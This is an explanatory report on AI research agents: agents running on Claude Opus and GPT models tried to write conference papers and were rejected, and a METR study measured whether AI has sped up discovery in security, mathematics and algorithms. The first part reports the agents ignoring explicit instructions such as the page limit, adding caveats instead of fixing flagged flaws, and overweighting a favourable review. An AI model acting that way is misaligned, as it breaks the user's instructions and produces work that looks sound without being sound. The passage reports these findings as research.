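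One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It got six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for running experiments, a computer and web access. The original researchers then graded the papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

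They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, searching the literature thoroughly and forming hypotheses similar to the researchers' first ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped any that failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The second agent's paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind it had tried would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

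More time or money would probably not have helped much, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without reviewing them.

While they worked, the agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. When an outside reviewing tool gave a more favorable review, both agents gave it too much weight.

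Here the models identified their mistakes but could not correct them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can judge research better than AI agents can produce it, developers might use the reviews as a training signal, as they do with other verifiers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject any paper.

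The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments, got outside reviews by email and resolved every technical obstacle but one. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all the failures on one of the two tasks, so they weren't peculiar to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. In October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) described agents that also chose their own questions and produced five papers. AI reviewers rated these papers as borderline or better for a workshop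 but below main-conference standard, with low novelty.

These failures are compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic. An agent that implements ideas well but judges them badly is still very useful to a researcher with good judgment. The researcher who told METR about trying far more ideas was describing that kind of help. The agent's poor judgment would be a problem in a loop without people. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of it consists of raising well-defined scores, agents could do much of it without learning to recognise a dead end.

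### Discoveries outside the AI companies

Researchers elsewhere use many of the same models, so a large effect of AI on research should also show up in public records. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of discovery in three fields around January 2026.

The clearest change was in computer security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the data-transfer program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew far more slowly, rising by 10% over six months in one database while reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Some of the additional discoveries are therefore less important, although attackers sometimes take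 years to exploit a flaw.

Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August, though Cunningham and Rush found the speedup hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 a month to 743, but paper counts, like counts of lines of code, are a poor measure of progress. In a December analysis on LessWrong, however, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

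METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records of progress in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. One record tracks a contest to train a small language model to a fixed score in the least time on fixed hardware. AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest with an image-recognition model, an AI system cut the best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not unusual compared with past improvements. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

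Cunningham and Rush were puzzled by this, because a January 2026 study had used a simple model and very little computing to set new records on all five optimisation problems it attempted. They suggest several explanations. People have spent much more money on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to win programming contests. Some problems may suit language models better than others. Poor data could also hide an acceleration.

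AI companies also have an obvious reason to keep their best algorithms secret, and may be doing so. At least one company, Anthropic, limits what outsiders can do with its models. When it released Claude Fable 5, it said it had made the model less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Outsiders also have far less compute for experiments and no access to the newest internal models.

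The contests are therefore a weak test of METR's estimate for Anthropic. They do count against the idea that any group with a good public model can now improve algorithms several times as fast, because contest entries can be checked easily and reliably, which should suit AI well. In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply large numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. This was a theoretical advance, which the running times and chess ratings in METR's records would not measure.
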